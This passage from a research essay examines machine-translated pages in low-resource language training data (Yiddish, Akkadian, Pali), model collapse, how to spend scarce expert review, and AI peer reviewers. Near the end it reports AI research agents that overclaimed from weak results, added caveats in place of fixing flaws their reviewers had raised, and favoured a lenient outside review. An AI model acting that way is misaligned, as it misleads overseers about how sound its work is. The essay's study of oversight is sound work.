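The best evidence comes from Yiddish, which has about a million speakers. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a collection of web pages widely used to train language models. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic translations of the same site, and inspected hundreds of sites by hand.

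Of about 144,000 pages labelled as Yiddish, 42% came from known Yiddish sources and at least 30% were machine translations. Another 22% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. Excluding the Hebrew pages and the small unclassified remainder, about 41% of the pages were machine translations.

The machine-translated pages also have a recognisable fault, because translation programs tend to use Germanic words in place of Yiddish words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin. Many everyday Yiddish words have such origins, including the usual word for "family". Katz and colleagues counted the Hebrew and Aramaic words on the web pages and in translations into Yiddish by two models: Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta, and MameLoshnLM, a version of Llama they had trained further on 915 million words of genuine Yiddish.

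| Text | Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin |
|---|---|
| Web pages from native sources | 10.2% |
| Machine-translated web pages | 3.6% |
| Test passages, original Yiddish | 6.2% |
| Test passages, translated by Llama | 1.6% |
| Test passages, translated by MameLoshnLM | 4.7% |

Katz and colleagues note that Llama uses even fewer of these words than the machine-translated web pages do. The two figures come from different kinds of text, so it is fairer to compare each with native writing of the same kind. The machine-translated pages use these words at 35% of the native rate, and Llama uses them at 26%. This is still what we would expect if Llama had learned from such pages.

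But Katz and colleagues had to infer what Llama was trained on. A model trained on very little Yiddish of any quality might also fall back on German, which it handles much better. The extra training raised Llama's score on one difficult set of verb forms from 5% to 51%, but that much new Yiddish would probably have helped whether the original problem was bad text or too little text. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same model twice on equal amounts of Yiddish, once with the machine-translated pages and once without.

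An automatic score would not have revealed the missing vocabulary. COMET, one of the scores that did poorly on good translations of Galen, correlated only weakly (.23) with the number of expected Hebrew-origin words in a translation.

### How errors could build up

Suppose that a share s of each new training set is uncorrected output from the previous machine, and the rest is correct human text. The new machine repeats the errors it was trained on and makes some new ones of its own. If e is the old machine's error rate and n is the rate of new errors, the new machine's error rate is

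s × e + n

If s stays below 1, the error rate rises towards a limit of n ÷ (1 − s). The table assumes that the first machine learned only from human text and that n is 5%.

| Share of machine output (s) | First machine | Fifth machine | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 5% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.7% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% | 20.5% | 50% |
| 100% | 5% | 25% | none |

Errors persist but level off if every round of training includes some fresh human text. Otherwise they grow until nearly everything is wrong. If 41% of the training text were machine-translated, the share found among the Yiddish pages, errors would level off at 1.7 times the first machine's rate.

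Correction helps most when s is high. Correcting half of the errors in the output before training on it would lower the limit at s = 90% from 50% to about 9%.

The formula treats all errors alike, but a machine may not repeat an occasional error if most of the examples it learns from are correct. An error that the previous machine made every time is more dangerous. If a machine always translates *an-na-ku* as "I", its output gives the next machine many more examples of "I" and none of "lead".

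### What happens in experiments

Researchers call a severe version of this process model collapse. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes a typical experiment. In it, researchers fine-tune a language model on human text, then give it the openings of human-written passages to continue. They fine-tune the original model on these continuations and repeat the cycle for a fixed number of generations.

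The best-known result, from Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, is that rare things disappear first. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, rare events in the original data vanish and the model's behaviour narrows. To see why, suppose a word occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the word, in which case a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn it. After five such rounds, about 73% of words that started out this rare would be gone. If the original text stayed in the training set, none of them would disappear.

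This is why experiments on model collapse have had such different results. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that collapse is inevitable when each generation's output completely replaces the real data, and reports that keeping even 1% real data changes this outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a review from August 2026, also reports that collapse is inevitable on purely synthetic data, and that several studies reduced it by adding real data in every generation instead of replacing it. One of those studies found that this works only if the share of real data stays high enough.

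A much gloomier result, which *Context Collapse* attributes to Dohmatob and colleagues, is that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the finding about 1% real data because "collapse" means different things in the two cases. In the 1% finding, it means that errors keep growing from one generation to the next. In the 0.1% result, it means that adding more data no longer makes the model much better, though the model may remain perfectly usable. In one theoretical calculation of this kind, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is real and a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic.

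Translation systems also have their own form of collapse, which can occur in back-translation. In this method, one model translates a sentence into another language, and a second model learns to recover the original from the result. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) explains that if the first model starts to give the same output for every sentence, that output carries no information about the original, so the second model learns to ignore it and hallucinate plausible text. The team prevented this by mixing in other training material, but the proportions had to be right.

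A related method rewards a model when an English sentence survives a round trip into a low-resource language and back. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can reinforce systematic errors. If the model always uses the wrong foreign word for "lead" and always turns that word back into "lead", it will still get the full reward.

Newer remedies depend on knowing which text is reliable. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that keeps all the earlier data and adds new examples only after a strong, verified source has supplied the answers. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the remedies it surveys assume developers control the training loop, know which model produced the text or have correct labels. A developer collecting Greenlandic text from the web may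 have no such control, knowledge or labels.

### Have real models become worse?

Nobody seems to have shown that a widely used model got worse at a small language because of machine-translated pages, but the argument that it will happen is reasonable. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that machine output can easily outweigh a small body of human text. They expect the amount of generated text in a language to depend on how many people speak it, and the amount of human text online to depend more on money and access, so the share of generated text, s, would be highest for poor communities. They acknowledge that the share could instead be about the same everywhere, in which case large languages might suffer first.

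Their own demonstration is weak. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model trained mainly on English, to measure how surprising sentences in various languages were, then added generated sentences and measured again. They reported that low-resource languages shifted most, but the two they singled out, Swedish and Polish, have plenty of digital text. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary and note that most experiments on collapse have used theoretical models, tightly controlled data or well-resourced languages.

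A shortage of training data alone could explain much of the poor output. *M-GATE* (2026), a comparison of models across many languages, found that translation quality closely followed how much of a language was in the training data. Maltese did far better than its small share of the web would predict. The paper suggests this is because Maltese, as an official EU language, has carefully prepared translations.

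Machine-translated text is not always harmful as training material. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites studies of Arabic, Indian languages and multilingual training in which models trained on machine-translated text did about as well on tests as models trained on native text. But researchers chose the translated text deliberately, and translation programs handle Arabic much better than Greenlandic.

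Tests can also hide the damage. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) explains that many languages have only translated tests, so a model that has learned the habits of translated text is tested on text with the same habits. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, gave several models school maths problems in Greek, some translated by people and some by a model from the same commercial family as the one that had produced their training material. The original model solved 95.6% of the human-translated problems and 90.7% of the machine-translated ones. A version with further training scored 93.6% and 95.3%, so the machine-translated test reversed the ranking. With only 250 human-translated problems, the two-point gap between the models on that set could be chance, but the original model's drop of nearly five points on the machine-translated set probably wasn't.

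### Languages with no native speakers left

Akkadian, like Greenlandic, has little text and few people to check it, but its translation errors would be harder to notice. Any Greenlander can see when a sentence badly translated into Greenlandic is wrong, whereas translations from Akkadian are in English and would stay fluent because there is so much human English to train on. They would become less faithful to the tablets, and only a specialist can check for that. The closest parallel to the Greenlandic pages would be Akkadian composed by a program such as TabletCraft, if someone later collected it as genuine.

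Akkadian will also never gain new text from native speakers. Excavators still find tablets, but specialists have to read them before their contents can correct a machine's mistakes. Suppose the stock of human translations stays fixed, each machine adds an equal amount of output, and developers keep everything for training. By the tenth machine, human translations make up a tenth of the training set. If each machine introduces 5% new errors, the tenth would be wrong 14.6% of the time, compared with 50% if each machine learned only from the previous one. Under these assumptions, keeping the human translations slows the growth of errors considerably but doesn't stop it.

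Assyriology has one advantage over the Wikipedia editions. Neural translation of Akkadian into English dates only from 2023, so earlier published translations are almost certainly human work. Developers can set those aside for training and testing, even if nobody recorded whether a person or a machine produced the later ones.

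## How should a few hours of expert time be spent?

A specialist who has time to check only some of a machine's translations can pick them at random, start with the texts that matter most, or start with the translations most likely to be wrong. Researchers use the medical term "triage" for deciding which outputs to check first.

In the earlier example, specialists who checked 500 of 10,000 translations at random caught 90 of the 2,000 wrong ones. Suppose they instead use a warning sign to choose 500 translations, of which 60% are wrong. If they still notice 90% of the wrong ones they read, they catch 270, three times as many for the same work, but 1,730 remain. Even if the warning sign were perfect and all 500 translations were wrong, they would catch only 450. Triage finds more errors per hour, but most remain because the specialists still read only one translation in twenty.

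### Rare words as a warning

Counting rare words, as the Galen team proposed, can flag a risky passage before anyone has translated or even read it. Metzger built a fuller measure of this kind for Pali, called source novelty, from four properties of a passage:

- how many of its content words occur in ten or fewer documents in the Pali corpus
- how many of its five-character strings occur in three or fewer
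- how many stock phrases of five to ten words it contains
- how closely it resembles the five most similar passages elsewhere.

Metzger converted each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and combined them:

novelty = (rare words + rare strings − stock phrases − resemblance) ÷ 4

Suppose a passage is 2 standard deviations above average for rare words and 1 above for rare strings, but 1 below for stock phrases and 0.5 below for resemblance. Being below average on the last two adds to novelty, so the passage's novelty is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or about 1.1. That puts it in Metzger's high-novelty band, which began at 0.23.

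The same counts should work on transliterated Akkadian, though nobody seems to have tried them, and editors' inconsistent spelling would make some common words look rare. The counts would not have caught the best-known errors of the 2023 network. It dropped *la*, which is one of the most common words in the language, and *an-na-ku* would have a high count because it also spells "I".

### What the Pali study found

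Metzger tested novelty against four other signals. Three models produced 46,479 translations of 15,493 passages, which were ranked by a rough first risk score. A panel of three stronger models then labelled 3,000 of the translations: the 500 riskiest, and 500 from each of five lower bands. The panel reported 207 major errors and 337 minor ones. Metzger personally labelled 500 of these 3,000 translations and found major errors in 91.

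Besides novelty, the signals were:

- disagreement, the distance in meaning between one model's translation and the average of the other two
- the distance in meaning between the Pali and the English, as an embedding model measures it
- back-translation, in which GPT-5.5 turned the English back into Pali and a program measured how much of the original wording returned
- GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment), the name for the marks out of 100 that machine judges gave from the Pali and the English alone.

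The table shows the share of major errors that a reviewer would catch by checking the riskiest 5%, 10% or 20% of the sample. "Novelty with disagreement" is the best mixture of the simpler signals, weighted 70% to 30%.

| Ranking | Whose labels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA, stronger judges | Panel | 59.4% | 81.6% | 94.7% |
| GEMBA, judges of the translators' class | Panel | 43.5% | 61.4% | 79.2% |
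| Novelty with disagreement | Panel | not given | 47.3% | 71.0% |
| Back-translation | Panel | not given | 46.4% | 67.1% |
| GEMBA, stronger judges | Metzger | 24.2% | 47.3% | 73.6% |
| GEMBA, judges of the translators' class | Metzger | 18.7% | 36.3% | 56.0% |

GEMBA looks much worse against Metzger's own labels, but much of the drop at the smaller budgets occurs because there are more major errors than translations to be checked. Checking 5% of the 500 translations means checking 25, which could catch at most 27.5% of the 91 major errors. GEMBA's first 25 included 22 of them. The comparison is fairer at 20%, where a perfect ranking could have caught every major error in either sample. At that budget, the share GEMBA caught fell from 94.7% with the panel's labels to 73.6% with Metzger's, probably in part because the stronger judges had also supplied the panel's labels.

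All these figures come from a sample with many obvious errors. Metzger also estimated how well the simpler signals would work on the whole collection. Checking the top 20% by novelty alone would catch 48.7% of major errors, compared with 40.9% for disagreement and 36.5% for the distance between the Pali and the English. The mixture of novelty and disagreement would catch 60.6%, down from 71.0% in the sample. GEMBA would probably also catch a smaller share on the whole collection than in the sample.

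No other signal added anything to the stronger judges' scores. Combining novelty with GEMBA's score at equal weight lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly, by the panel's labels, from 97.0% to 92.6%. At a 20% budget, novelty found only two major errors that GEMBA had missed. This is because novelty describes the source passage, so correct and incorrect translations of the same passage get the same score.

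Metzger still recommends using novelty first to choose which passages get the more expensive checks, but did not test the whole workflow. If only the top 20% by novelty went on to the judges, about half of the major errors would never reach them. A few model calls per translation cost much less than a specialist's time, so it seems better to have the judges mark everything and use novelty only for collections too large for that.

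The panel judged that about 18% of the 3,000 translations contained an error, close to the 20% in the example above, and that 98.7% of the top 5% ranked by GEMBA did. The example's 60% is modest by comparison. But the judges are far more familiar with Pali scripture than they are likely to be with unpublished tablets.

### Proposing an error, then testing it

A specialist who sees a low mark knows that something may be wrong but not where to look. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models name specific errors instead. They worked on mathematical proofs. AI systems can now produce more proofs than experts can read, and few of those for a hard problem are valid. Experts lose time on every invalid proof that reaches them, but discarding a valid one may lose a discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore tried to reject as many invalid proofs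 as possible while keeping the share of valid ones rejected below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

Their method has three steps:

1. A model splits the solution in two, and splits each half again. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part, with the full text always in view, and lists anything suspicious.
2. A validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each proposed error.
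3. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one proposed error received. The program rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold, chosen so that few valid solutions do.

The first step can err towards flagging too many possible errors because the second removes false alarms. Nie and colleagues reasoned that it is easier to test a specific objection than to find one, and their results support this. On research-level problems, a model asked to judge whole solutions ranked an invalid one as worse than a valid one 68% of the time. The equivalent figure for judging proposed errors was 90%.

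They tested the method on three sets of problems, using weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. The baseline was a vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, as the share of invalid solutions each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones.

| Test set | Invalid and valid solutions | Voting | Separate steps | With a trained validator |
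|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On Putnam100, voting let through 61.6% of the invalid solutions and the separate steps let through 29.6%, so experts would have about half as many invalid solutions to read. The average reduction across the three sets was 46%, or 57% after Nie and colleagues gave the validator extra training. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not close the gap, because the baseline's results stayed about the same.

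The saving matters most when valid solutions are rare. If one solution in ten is valid, an expert using the voting filter on Putnam100 would read 6.8 solutions for each valid one found. The separate steps lower this to 3.8, and the trained validator lowers it to 2.0.

These are best-case figures, because the team chose each threshold using the same solutions it reported on. In a stricter test, the team set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. The method then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting under the same rule rejected none. The 5% limit is also rough, since it allows only one wrong rejection in a set with 35 or 37 valid solutions.

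With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints the team examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after correction.

Nobody seems to have tried this division of labour on translations, but it suits them. A specialist can settle in seconds a claim such as "The Akkadian has *la* before the verb and the English has no negation". A claim about a rare plant name would be less useful, because the specialist may know the word no better than the translator did.

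Unlike triage, a filter of this kind could also reject translations without using any of a specialist's time. If it worked as well on the 10,000 translations as on Putnam100, which is a large assumption, it would hold back 1,400 of the 2,000 wrong ones and 400 of the 8,000 right ones. The remaining 8,200 would include 600 wrong translations, or 7.3%.

### Which errors matter most

The translation most likely to be wrong isn't always the best one to check. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank outputs by

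risk × how easily a reviewer can fix the error × its impact ÷ the time the check takes

Consider a treaty with a 10% chance of a serious mistranslation, 200 likely readers and a checking time of two hours. If a specialist could fix any error in it, its value is 0.1 × 200 ÷ 2 = 10. A ration list with a 60% chance of error, five readers and a checking time of half an hour scores 0.6 × 5 ÷ 0.5 = 6. The treaty should come first, although it is much less likely to be wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

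Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk and ranking by value found almost the same number of wrong answers. But about 102 of the wrong answers found by value could be fixed from the evidence supplied, compared with 43 of those found by risk.

However, the value ranking favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and in one detailed run it never sent the reviewer an answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. It also left more error, weighted by severity, than the ranking by risk. The team had chosen the values for impact and ease of repair itself, and used a fixed rule in place of a reviewer. A specialist who followed such a ranking too closely could spend their time correcting numerals and leave mistranslated legal terms in place.

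It is hard to predict how much an unpublished tablet will matter, since nobody knows who will want it. One answer is to check lines on request. A historian who wants to quote a line first asks a specialist to check it against the tablet. Few lines are ever quoted, so specialists spend their time where an error would do harm. This doesn't help a historian who counts every payment in 5,000 contracts. No single line matters much to the count and nobody can check them all, so that historian needs to know the error rate.

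### Why some checks must stay random

Targeted checks don't show how common errors are in the whole collection. In the example, 60% of the 500 targeted translations are wrong. Applying that rate to the whole collection would overestimate the number of wrong translations as 6,000 instead of 2,000.

Suppose the specialists use 100 of their 500 checks on translations chosen at random. Those checks catch about 18 errors and the other 400 catch 216, so the total is 234 errors instead of 270. But the random checks also let the specialists estimate that they would notice errors in about 18% of all the translations, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 27%. The estimate is imprecise, but the historian can conclude from it that one payment in five may be wrong and that the error rate is almost certainly higher than one in a hundred.

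Random checks are also the only way to find the kinds of error that a warning sign systematically misses. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives an example from questions about finance. Reviewing the 20% of answers where the model's output looked most uncertain caught only 7% to 25% of the wrong answers that looked confident. A random 20% would have caught about 20% of them, so at worst the warning sign did much worse than chance on the errors that readers are least likely to question. Signals taken from inside the model caught 26% to 40%.

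In the Pali study, about 90% of the estimated 1,363 major errors lay outside the 500 translations that the rough first score ranked as riskiest. Of those 500, 28% had major errors, compared with 1.8% in the bottom fifth. But the bottom fifth contained 9,295 translations, so it held an estimated 167 major errors, more than the 140 in the top 500. Metzger could estimate these totals only because the sample included random picks from every band. The raw major error rate in the sample was 6.9%, but weighting each band by its size lowered it to 2.9%.

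A specialist can divide random checks among bands in several ways. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares some of them for model answers grouped by the model's confidence, and requires at least one check in every group. The most precise estimate comes from Neyman allocation, which gives each band a share of the checks in proportion to

size of band × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

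For the Pali bands, Neyman allocation would give the riskiest 500 translations only 3% of the checks because they are a small part of the collection. Someone who wanted to catch errors would start by reading all 500. Estimating the overall error rate and catching errors require such different checks that a team should decide in advance how many checks each aim gets. Neyman allocation also depends on the error rates that the checks are meant to discover, so a team would start with a small even sample and adjust.

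The right number of random checks depends on what people will do with the translations. A fifth seems reasonable at first, when nobody knows how well the warning sign works, and again whenever the translation model or the genre changes. Even if 100 random checks found no errors, the error rate could be 3%, or 300 wrong translations in 10,000.

### Checking now or training new specialists

Better triage gets more from existing specialists, but only training can add to their number, and that takes years. Brown University's *Egyptology and Assyriology* page lists three years of full-time study, reading knowledge of two modern research languages, examinations, teaching and a dissertation. Its *E&A Graduate Student Handbook 2023-24* guarantees doctoral students six years of funding.

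Suppose a specialist who can check 100 texts a year spends a fifth of that time for six years training one student, leaving 120 texts unchecked. If the student then checks 100 texts a year, they make up for the loss in just over a year and check 3,000 texts over a 30-year career. If only one student in three finds a post, training each new specialist leaves 360 texts unchecked, which is still less than four years' work. On these assumptions, it is a mistake for a field to spend all its time on checking, though the benefit of training comes only after six years, during which unchecked errors spread.

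The calculation leaves out salaries, and posts are probably the tighter limit. Nobody seems to have published a worldwide count of students or jobs in Assyriology, but the scattered evidence is not encouraging:

- Brown's department of Egyptology and Assyriology is one of at least six there that admitted no new doctoral students for 2026–27, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *PhD admissions paused in at least six humanities, social science departments* (2025). The university cited a budget deficit, among other reasons.
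- The University of Chicago paused admissions to most of its humanities doctorates for the same year. Chicago Maroon's *UChicago to cut some Ph.D., masters admissions for 2026-27* lists Middle Eastern studies among the departments affected. In *Building the Future of Arts & Humanities at UChicago* (2025), the dean, Deborah Nelson, called it a one-time pause, and UChicago's *Admissions Process* page has since invited applications for autumn 2027.
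- SOAS, in London, decided in 2020 to end its teaching of Assyriology, and research there soon followed. An *Editorial* (2025) in the journal *Iraq* blames market pressures.
- German universities had 199.5 professorships in ancient cultures and languages in 1997 and 157.5 in 2015, according to Forschung & Lehre's *Weitgehend stabil* (2015). That group covers many subjects besides Assyriology, and nearly all of the fall came before 2011.
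- A post in Assyriology at Harvard that the International Association for Assyriology advertised for 2025 was half-time and lasted one year.

One missed year at two American universities doesn't prove a lasting decline, and two of these items are old. But a field with perhaps a few hundred readers can lose its only expert in a period or genre when one person retires. Theresia Bauer, then science minister of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, said when she announced a fund for small subjects in 2016 that such expertise is almost impossible to recover once lost (Wissenschaftsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Neuer Fonds sichert Zukunft der 'Kleinen Fächer'* (2016)).

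Experts can check translations and train students in the same hours. LMU Munich's advertisement *Student Assistants in Assyriology at the ERC Project* offers bachelor's and master's students paid work verifying the labels on cuneiform signs and drafting transliterations. Students could check machine translations in a similar way. A second-year student of Akkadian can see that a negation, a number or a whole clause is missing, and can pass harder questions to a teacher, whose corrections would improve the translation and train the student. Students who learn from machine drafts may pick up the machine's misreadings, so they should translate some of the texts before seeing the draft.

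### When is a labelled draft better than nothing?

Most translations will go unchecked however well specialists spend their time, so someone has to decide whether to publish them. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, B the benefit to a reader of a correct one and H the harm of a wrong one. Publishing does more good than harm if

(1 − e) × B > e × H

If 20% of translations are wrong, publishing them is worthwhile as long as a wrong one does less than four times as much harm as a correct one does good. For the translations of Galen's recipe book, 57% of which had a critical error, the harm would have to be less than about three-quarters of the good.

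The harm from a mistranslated draft depends mainly on how people use it. If an economic historian searches drafts for tablets that might mention tin, then has a specialist read the ten best candidates, a wrong draft wastes a little time, but quoting it in a book can do lasting damage. Drafts are therefore most useful for finding texts. For that purpose, a database could publish less than a translation, such as the genre, names and goods, with a link to the transliteration.

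A machine draft is harder to justify when readers will act on it or treat it as authoritative. Metzger argues that for the scriptures of a living religion, translators, scholars and the communities concerned should help decide which errors matter and how to present machine translations.

Withholding a draft translation also protects readers less than it once did, because anyone can paste a transliteration from an online database into a chatbot. A specialist who spots an error in the chatbot's output cannot correct it for the next reader. If the transliteration is already public, publishing a labelled draft in the database is usually better, provided that the draft shows the error rate from random checks of similar texts and gives readers a way to request a specialist's check. If nobody has measured an error rate for that genre and period, the database should publish only the transliteration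 until specialists have checked a random sample.

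## What does the shortage of checkers teach about overseeing AI work in general?

Scientific journals are also short of reviewers. Article submissions to Elsevier rose from about 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, as Achim reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). On one major submission system, editors more than doubled their invitations to reviewers between 2018 and 2024, but the share accepted fell from 43% to 22%. With that fall, doubling the invitations would produce about the same number of acceptances as before.

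AI has made papers easier to produce. Achim cites estimates that scientists who adopted language models wrote 24% to 89% more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. In a more extreme case, described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of AI agents to make progress in several fields and gave them no ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

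Checking AI output usually takes less time than the AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The rest spent less, either because the output needed little checking or because they checked too little of it.

### When polish stops being evidence

Until recently, an English translation of a tablet was good evidence that somebody had read the Akkadian. Achim's model describes what happens to peer review when a finished product is no longer good evidence that somebody did the work behind it.

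In the model, researchers know how good their projects are, but the journal's editor doesn't. The editor can see only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts, which the researcher chooses. The editor tries to establish as much reliable knowledge as possible, and announces in advance how thoroughly reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Reviewers volunteer their time before they know which papers they will get, and they offer more when an hour of reviewing establishes more reliable knowledge.

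Scope helps the editor only if weaker researchers find ambitious papers too expensive to imitate. That requires

gain to a weaker researcher from being treated as ambitious ≤ extra cost of producing an ambitious paper

Suppose the gain is worth 10 and the extra cost is 15, so weaker researchers don't imitate. Then AI cuts the extra cost to 3. The editor can demand five times as much extra scope, which brings the cost back to 15, but reviewers have to read all of it. Or the editor can treat the two kinds of paper more alike until the gain falls to 3, which takes attention away from the best work. (These numbers are invented.)

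Achim proves that keeping the gain at a fixed level eventually takes more reviewer time than any fixed limit allows. Once work is easy enough to produce, making it easier never increases the knowledge that a given amount of reviewing establishes, and may reduce it. Reviewers then offer less time because their hours achieve less, which adds to the loss. Suppose the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the time given, and 10% more reviewing would establish 5% more knowledge. A 3% loss with reviewer time unchanged then becomes a 4% loss after reviewers cut their hours.

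To reach these results, Achim assumes that AI reduces the effort of writing papers but not of reviewing them, that the number of researchers and the quality of their projects stay fixed, and that reviewers care only about how much their work contributes. Achim doesn't estimate how far the effort of writing must fall before the decline starts, so the model doesn't show that journals have reached that point.

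The most useful result for translation is that easier production would never reduce the knowledge that review establishes if the editor could see quality directly. The harm arises because quality is hidden, and there is some evidence that it is becoming harder to see. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, in which sophisticated writing was associated with greater publication success for human-written manuscripts but less success for those written with a language model's help.

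The assumption about the cost of reviewing is the easiest to challenge, because AI can also review papers.

### How AI reviewers compare with scientists

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, used AI to review all 22,977 of its main submissions for 2026. The paper also presents the most detailed test of such reviews. The researchers took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the published reports of the human reviewers, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

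| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct ones mattered. The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have raised that share, since human reviewers had no limit and also list typos and small requests. The ratings are also less reliable than the decimals suggest. When a second scientist rated 27 of the papers, the two raters agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but most criticisms were correct, so much of that agreement could be due to chance, and kappa was only .28.

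Kim and colleagues also compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. When they paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, 21.0% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. For two human reviewers, the figure was 3.1%. (The paper's detailed analysis gives 20.9% and 3.4%.)

These percentages count matches among all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each reviewer. Two reviewers who made the same five distinct criticisms would match in only 5 of 25 pairs, or 20%, so 21% indicates heavy overlap. But shorter lists raise the percentage. The human reviewers made about nine criticisms each and the AI reviewers about four, so the sevenfold difference overstates how much more alike the AI reviewers were.

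One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and all three together raised 46.3%. If each had found points independently of the others, the three would have reached about 61%. They also missed four in ten of the human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported, though they might have raised some of these if they had not been limited to five criticisms.

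The scientists' comments help explain the AI reviewers' mistakes. They most often complained that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, routinely keep internal. In 37 comments, scientists noted that a reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude wrote that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation.

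The AI reviewers were better at tedious work. They read the code submitted with a paper and found places where it didn't match the text. This impressed one scientist, who admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

### A hundred planted errors

Kim and colleagues could judge only the criticisms that reviewers made. To find out what reviewers miss, Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools.

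The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Litvak concluded that combining systems is a good way to find more errors, since their misses are only partly correlated.

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statement that the paper reported every measure and every excluded participant, and no system flagged its absence. If the eleven systems in the published ranking had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so seven such errors among 100 suggest that the systems share a weakness. Some of them are versions of the same model, which makes shared misses more likely.

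An Assyriologist can find omissions in an English translation by comparing it with the Akkadian. A reviewer of a scientific paper has no complete version to compare it with, so they must know what the paper should contain to notice that something is missing.

The test is weak evidence of what share of the errors in real papers the systems would find. Litvak's first set of planted errors was too easy, so he made the later ones subtler, and a different set would have given different scores. A language model decided which comments matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its decisions. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and the eleven systems together made 3,641. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may describe real flaws in the original papers, but a specialist would have to read them all to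 find out. Combining systems therefore finds more errors but takes up more of specialists' scarce time.

### Finished work that specialists rejected

Reviewers must not only find flaws but also decide which ones are fatal, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues show in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

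The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader called a "huge leap".

The agents had also sought AI reviews of their drafts, as instructed. The system's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it named many of the flaws that the authors later considered most serious, such as hand-picked examples. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints. The agents treated them all as similarly serious and responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient verdict from one outside reviewing tool.

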